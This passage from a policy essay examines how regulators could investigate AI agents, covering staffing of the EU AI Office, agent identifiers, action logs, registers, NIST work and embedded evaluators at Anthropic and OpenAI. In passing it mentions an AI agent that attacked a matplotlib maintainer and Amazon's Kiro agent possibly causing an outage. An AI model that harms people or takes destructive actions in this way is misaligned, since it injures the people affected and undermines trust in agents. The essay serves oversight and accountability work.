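The comparison somewhat exaggerates the AI Office's disadvantage, because EU officials pay no national income tax on their salaries and many receive allowances. The companies' figures also come partly from websites where employees report their own pay. Even so, a specialist could probably double their income by leaving for an AI company. Gardhouse and colleagues add that the AI Office has no clear plan for getting the computing power for serious evaluations, while the British institute has priority access to national supercomputers.

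National authorities may be even more understaffed. Germany's draft law provided for 100 posts, but these staff would also run a testing scheme and a help desk for companies. Few smaller countries are likely to hire enough specialists to investigate an agent on their own, which is a reason to give the AI Office more of the work as well as more staff.

### Identifiers, logs and registers

More staff would help little if investigators could not tell which agent did what. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) discusses identifiers, activity logs and real-time monitoring as ways to make agents traceable.

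An identifier would link an agent to its owner, as a number plate does for a car. If the agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer had carried one, the maintainer could have learned which account ran it, or asked a court to order the registry to disclose the owner. But people can remove identifiers from open-source agents, and an agent that breaks into a company would be unlikely to show one. Websites could refuse agents without an identifier, but this would also shut out some harmless ones. Identifiers could also greatly reduce privacy. If a person's agent had a permanent identifier, companies could link the bank visits, medical appointments and purchases it made for that person. Identifiers that changed from site to site would reduce this tracking, but the registry that linked them to real people would become a valuable target for thieves.

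Action logs provide more evidence. A complete record of Kiro's actions and permissions could probably settle most of the dispute over what caused the outage at Amazon. One of the draft European standards covers the logs that high-risk systems must keep, according to Nannini and colleagues. But a log records what an agent did more reliably than why, and an investigator may need logs from several companies. Logs also contain other people's information. An office agent that reads email could copy every customer's complaint and colleague's sick note into its log. Storing the time and type of each action, but keeping the contents encrypted unless there is an investigation, would reduce this exposure.

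A public register would show which agents are on the market and who is responsible for them. The EU already plans a database of high-risk systems, though Gardhouse and colleagues note that entries on law enforcement and migration will not be public. A register poses little privacy risk if it lists companies' products, but much more if individuals must register the agents they run at home. It would list a recruitment agent but not a general office agent that somebody later used for recruitment. It also would not record what any agent does.

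In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to support industry-led standards, open protocols for agents, and research on their security and identity. NIST's cybersecurity centre has also proposed a project on giving agents their own identities and permissions within companies' existing login systems. This would let investigators distinguish an agent's actions from those of the employee whose account it might otherwise use. However, NIST's standards are generally voluntary, and this project concerns agents inside organisations more than those that hobbyists release onto the internet. Employers could also use records of agents' actions to monitor staff, since a log of everything an assistant did for an employee would reveal most of that person's working day.

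These measures would do little for users of companion chatbots, who already know which product they are using. The missing evidence is about how the chatbot affects them, and collecting it would mean monitoring intimate conversations.

### Assessors inside the developers

In autumn 2026 two developers began letting outsiders work inside their companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff members access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station in banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

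OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Such assessors could notice problems that no incident report would contain, like a test environment with an unintended connection to the internet. They may also see more than the regulator. The AI Office and its evaluators struggled to get access to some frontier models in 2026, and the EU spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos before the company agreed in June.

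But METR has less power and independence than bank examiners, who work for the state and whose agency can order a bank to change what it does. METR can only report what it finds, and Anthropic could presumably end the arrangement. An assessor that wants to keep its access also has a reason to be tactful, even if nobody asks it to be.

The limits on publication are partly justified, since a report explaining how to bypass a model's safeguards could help an attacker. The public cannot tell whether a redaction protects security or the company's reputation, but a regulator could check. Lawmakers could let companies redact the published version but require them to send the full report to the AI Office or its state equivalent.
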